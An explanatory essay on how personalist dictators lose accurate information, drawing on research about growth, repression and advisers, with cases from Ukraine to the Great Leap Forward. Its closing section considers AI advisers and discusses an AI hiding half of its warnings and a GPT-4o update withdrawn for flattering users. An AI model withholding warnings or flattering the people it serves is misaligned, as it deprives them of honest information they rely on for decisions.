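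Personalist rulers are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them, according to research cited in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), by the author of a book on the failed Iraqi and Libyan programmes. Shuffling officials and punishing people who report bad news can ruin a weapons programme in the same way as an army.

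### Repression and growth

Repression also tends to rise as power becomes more personal. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used a graded measure of personalism in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* and concluded that personalization leads to more repression and less respect for human rights. But the repression may come first, if a leader uses it to remove his colleagues.

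Personalist regimes appear to have a worse economic record than democracies or institutionalized autocracies, where a party, legislature or officer corps places real checks on the ruler. According to Blattman and colleagues, average growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist regimes. After fifty years at these rates, an economy would be about 3.3, 3.1 and 2 times its original size, respectively.

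Those averages cannot show that personal rule slows growth, because the countries differ in many other ways. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated the following equation for each country c and year t:

y(c,t) = αA(c,t) + βP(c,t) + four earlier years of y + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per person. A is 1 for any autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and P is 1 for a personalist autocracy and 0 otherwise. So α compares institutionalized autocracies with democracies, β compares personalist autocracies with institutionalized ones, and α + β compares personalist autocracies with democracies. The country effect removes lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect removes worldwide booms and slumps. The equation includes earlier incomes because regimes often change during a recession, which would otherwise look like a result of the change.

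The estimate of α was not clearly different from zero for any measure. The table gives β for the six measures of personal rule, as a percentage of income in the first year after a change of regime.

| Measure of personal rule | Personalist compared with institutionalized autocracy | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Sumner's power consolidation | −1.0% | Yes |
| Number of bodies able to veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |
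| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's older regime types | −0.6% | No |
| Polity's constraints on the executive | +0.1% | No |
| Geddes, Wright and Frantz's index | +0.1% | No |
| V-Dem's presidentialism | +0.2% | No |

Blattman and colleagues conclude that where autocracy harms the economy, personalist regimes account for the harm. That is a fair summary of the table, but four of the six measures show no clear harm, including the index used in much of the research on how leaders gain power. That index gives more weight to the security forces, and investors may care less about who commands the ruler's guards than about whether a party or legislature can stop him from taking their property.

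The reasons for slower growth also depend on how personalist rule is measured. By Gandhi and Sumner's measure, private investment was about 4% lower in personalist autocracies than in institutionalized ones, and the chance of riots in a given year was nine percentage points higher. By a measure that counts veto-holders, personalist autocracies had fewer children in school, higher child mortality and more civil war. Neither measure showed a consistent difference in inflation, trade or market reform.

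Reading any of these figures as an effect of personal rule assumes that, when the regime changed, nothing else was about to move the economy off the path predicted by its previous four years of income. That assumption would fail if a leader saw a slump coming and purged his rivals before the slump could make them bolder.

Jones and Olken (2005), cited in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), studied leaders who died unexpectedly. The economy can affect when a leader leaves office, but it has little influence on when one has a heart attack, so a change in growth after such a death is better evidence that the leader mattered. Jones and Olken found that individual leaders did the most harm to growth where nothing constrained them.

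### Why bad news doesn't reach the ruler

A ruler needs good information more when no colleague can veto his decisions, because nobody will stop him if he is wrong, but he is also likely to get less of it.

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear punishment hide their discontent, so a dictator who represses them more knows less about who wants him gone, and may end up less secure. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models this idea formally. In the model, once repression is severe enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. He may then mobilize his police when there is no threat, or hold them back when there is one.

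An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how much the missing information matters. Suppose a ruler loses 10 points by mobilizing and 50 if an uprising catches him unprepared. He should mobilize whenever the chance of an uprising is above 20%. If the chance is 30% every year and he can't tell the dangerous years from the safe ones, he will mobilize every year and lose 10 points each time, even though seven years in ten are safe on average. If he could tell them apart, he would mobilize only in the dangerous years, and his average loss would fall to 3 points a year.

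Gehlbach and colleagues find that elections with some real competition can ease the dilemma, because they reveal discontent in a way the ruler controls. Citizens may be worse off as a result, since a ruler who learns about discontent from elections depends less on what people are willing to tell him and so can repress them more.

Officials also have reasons to hide what they think. *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* (2025) examined more than 1,000 annual speeches that Russian governors gave to their regional legislatures between 2007 and 2023. Governors made their speeches more political after the arrest of fellow officials and paid close attention to how popular Vladimir Putin was. A governor who is afraid to sound lukewarm in public will probably hesitate to send Moscow bad news in private, although praise in a speech is not itself a false report.

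### Why a ruler might choose worse advisers

Fear explains why able advisers keep quiet. Egorov and Sonin explain why a ruler might prefer not to have able advisers at all.

In their model, the ruler chooses between a safe policy that costs him something and a risky one that costs nothing. He loses power only if he is vulnerable and takes the risk. His adviser sees a sign of whether he is vulnerable, which is right with probability θ, the adviser's competence. A challenger may offer the adviser a reward for hiding the danger. Let q be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, w the adviser's pay for loyalty and π his punishment if he lies and the ruler survives. Having seen a warning sign, he will hide it if the challenger's reward is greater than

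w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

This threshold falls as θ rises, because a competent adviser who sees a warning sign can be fairly sure that the ruler is in danger. He therefore runs less risk of backing the losing side than a less competent adviser, who can't trust his own judgement and so stays loyal.

The table uses invented numbers. The ruler is vulnerable three times in ten, and the safe policy lowers his payoff by 10. Advisers get 8 for loyalty and lose 17 if they lie and he survives. Challengers' rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so small rewards are more common than large ones.

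| | Adviser who is right 95% of the time | Adviser who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed to make him lie | 11.1 | 22.6 |
| Chance he hides a warning sign | 33% | 10% |
| Chance the ruler falls | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Chance the ruler pays for the safe policy | 21% | 34% |
| Ruler's expected cost if losing power costs 40 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Ruler's expected cost if losing power costs 70 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

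A ruler who would lose 40 by falling from power does better with the able adviser. If he would lose 70, he does better with the mediocre one, even though the ruler will then take expensive precautions more often than he needs to.

The danger of losing power depends partly on how the ruler has treated others. A ruler who has killed his defeated rivals can expect a new ruler to kill him too. Repression makes a challenge less likely for a while, but it also makes losing power more dangerous, so the ruler replaces able people with loyal ones and makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin call a regime caught in this cycle a degenerate autocracy. Their model also allows a milder pattern, in which winners spare losers and rulers can risk having competent advisers. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once, so losing it often did not end a leader's career or life.

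The model helps explain why a rational ruler might become badly informed over time. But the adviser in the model only judges whether the ruler is in danger. Egorov and Sonin assume that an adviser who judges danger badly will also give bad advice about wars and harvests. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

### Ukraine, Kuwait and the Great Leap Forward

Egorov and Sonin apply their theory to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Over more than two decades in power, Putin came to rely on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported it. At a televised meeting three days beforehand, he humiliated the head of foreign intelligence, who had stumbled over whether to recognize two breakaway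 Ukrainian regions.

By their account, Putin's decision to invade Ukraine did his regime great damage, and almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of the war. They say the evidence about how he made the decision is largely anecdotal. Some of it fits their model poorly. The ruler in their model lacks good advice because he hired weak advisers, whereas Putin chose not to listen to experts who could have warned him.

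Fear of Putin can't be the whole explanation either. American intelligence analysts had nothing to fear from him, yet many of them also expected Kyiv to fall within days, even though they had correctly predicted the invasion. Putin's own experience may have misled him too. In 2014 he decided to seize Crimea after consulting only a few security officials, and Russia lost very few lives. People who study disastrous decisions can easily overlook similar gambles that succeeded.

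Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 shows what can happen when nobody can object to a ruler's decision. Saddam Hussein had ruled for eleven years by then, and his colleagues had watched him send their friends to the firing squad. The army's chief of staff later said he learned of the invasion only after it had begun. An international coalition drove Iraq out within seven months, and Iraq paid reparations for decades.

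In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialize China quickly by putting peasants into huge communes. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government claimed nearly twice as much grain for 1958 as farmers had actually grown. It then used these figures to decide how much grain to take from the villages. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, had Peng dismissed and renewed the campaign. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. Most of the party's other leaders had shared in the original mistake by supporting the Leap at the start, but after Peng's dismissal few dared to tell Mao that it was failing.

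### Juntas make disastrous decisions too

On 2 April 1982 Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. President Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander, shared power with the heads of the navy and air force, and the navy's commander was especially keen to invade. The junta expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, but Britain sent a fleet, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June.

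The junta's members could veto one another, a check that a personalist regime lacks, but none of them wanted to, because all three were officers who wanted the islands and misjudged Britain in the same way. This fits Weeks's finding that juntas are more warlike than party regimes with strong civilian elites. Democracies can make similar errors. Egorov and Sonin cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, whose planners badly underestimated the cost of the aftermath.

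The main difference came after the defeat. Galtieri's fellow officers forced him out within days, and the regime gave way to an elected government the next year. Saddam lost Kuwait in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace*, which covers both regimes, examines why some authoritarian leaders are punished at home for failures abroad while others survive all but the worst defeats. A leader who expects his colleagues to remove him if he loses has a reason to be careful, though this did not make Galtieri careful enough.

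### Would AI advisers tell a ruler the truth?

An AI adviser has no family to protect and no career under the next government. In Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser who can't be tempted by a challenger's reward has no reason to hide a warning, so the ruler could have an adviser who is both competent and loyal. The table extends the earlier example to a ruler who would lose 70 by falling from power, and assumes that he follows the advice he gets.

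| Source of advice | Chance the ruler falls | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Able human, right 95% of the time | 10.9% | 9.8 |
| Less able human, right 80% of the time | 8.5% | 9.4 |
| Honest AI, right 95% of the time | 1.5% | 4.3 |
| The same AI, but it hides half of its warnings | 15.8% | 12.6 |
| Honest AI with false data, right 60% of the time | 12% | 13.0 |
| No adviser, always choosing the safe policy | 0% | 10 |

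An honest and accurate AI adviser would more than halve this ruler's expected losses. It would help repressive rulers most, because they have the most to lose and the least reason to trust able people. But the ruler would do better with the mediocre human adviser if the AI hid more than about 30% of its warnings, or if false data cut its accuracy below about 75%.

Even without fear, an AI model can leave out warnings if its training rewarded agreeable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because its answers had begun to flatter users and praise obviously bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' ratings, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Developers can train models to be less flattering, but a ruler may not want that. He could keep replacing models until he found one that gave agreeable answers,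 much as he might replace ministers. A model trained by his staff to predict his preferences would be especially unlikely to generate a warning that they were mistaken.

False data would be a problem even for an AI model that never flattered the ruler. In 1958, an AI system that relied on the reports of Chinese county officials would have reported a record harvest. A modern system could compare such reports with satellite images of the fields, which local officials can't easily falsify. It would have more trouble predicting whether Ukrainians would fight or whether Britain would send a fleet, because no sensor measures such intentions and the people who know the answer may be afraid to give it.

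An AI system could be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for human advisers. Egorov and Sonin show that when a ruler has two advisers instead of one, each needs a larger reward to lie, because he is less sure that the challenger will win. The ruler can then risk appointing more competent people. Using an AI system to check a general's report might have the same effect, as long as neither the general nor a challenger controlled it.

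The ruler can still ignore a correct warning. In the spring of 1941, Stalin's spies told him repeatedly that Germany was about to invade, and he dismissed their reports as disinformation. In June his senior generals asked to put the border troops on full alert. He refused until the night of the attack, and nobody in the government could overrule him.
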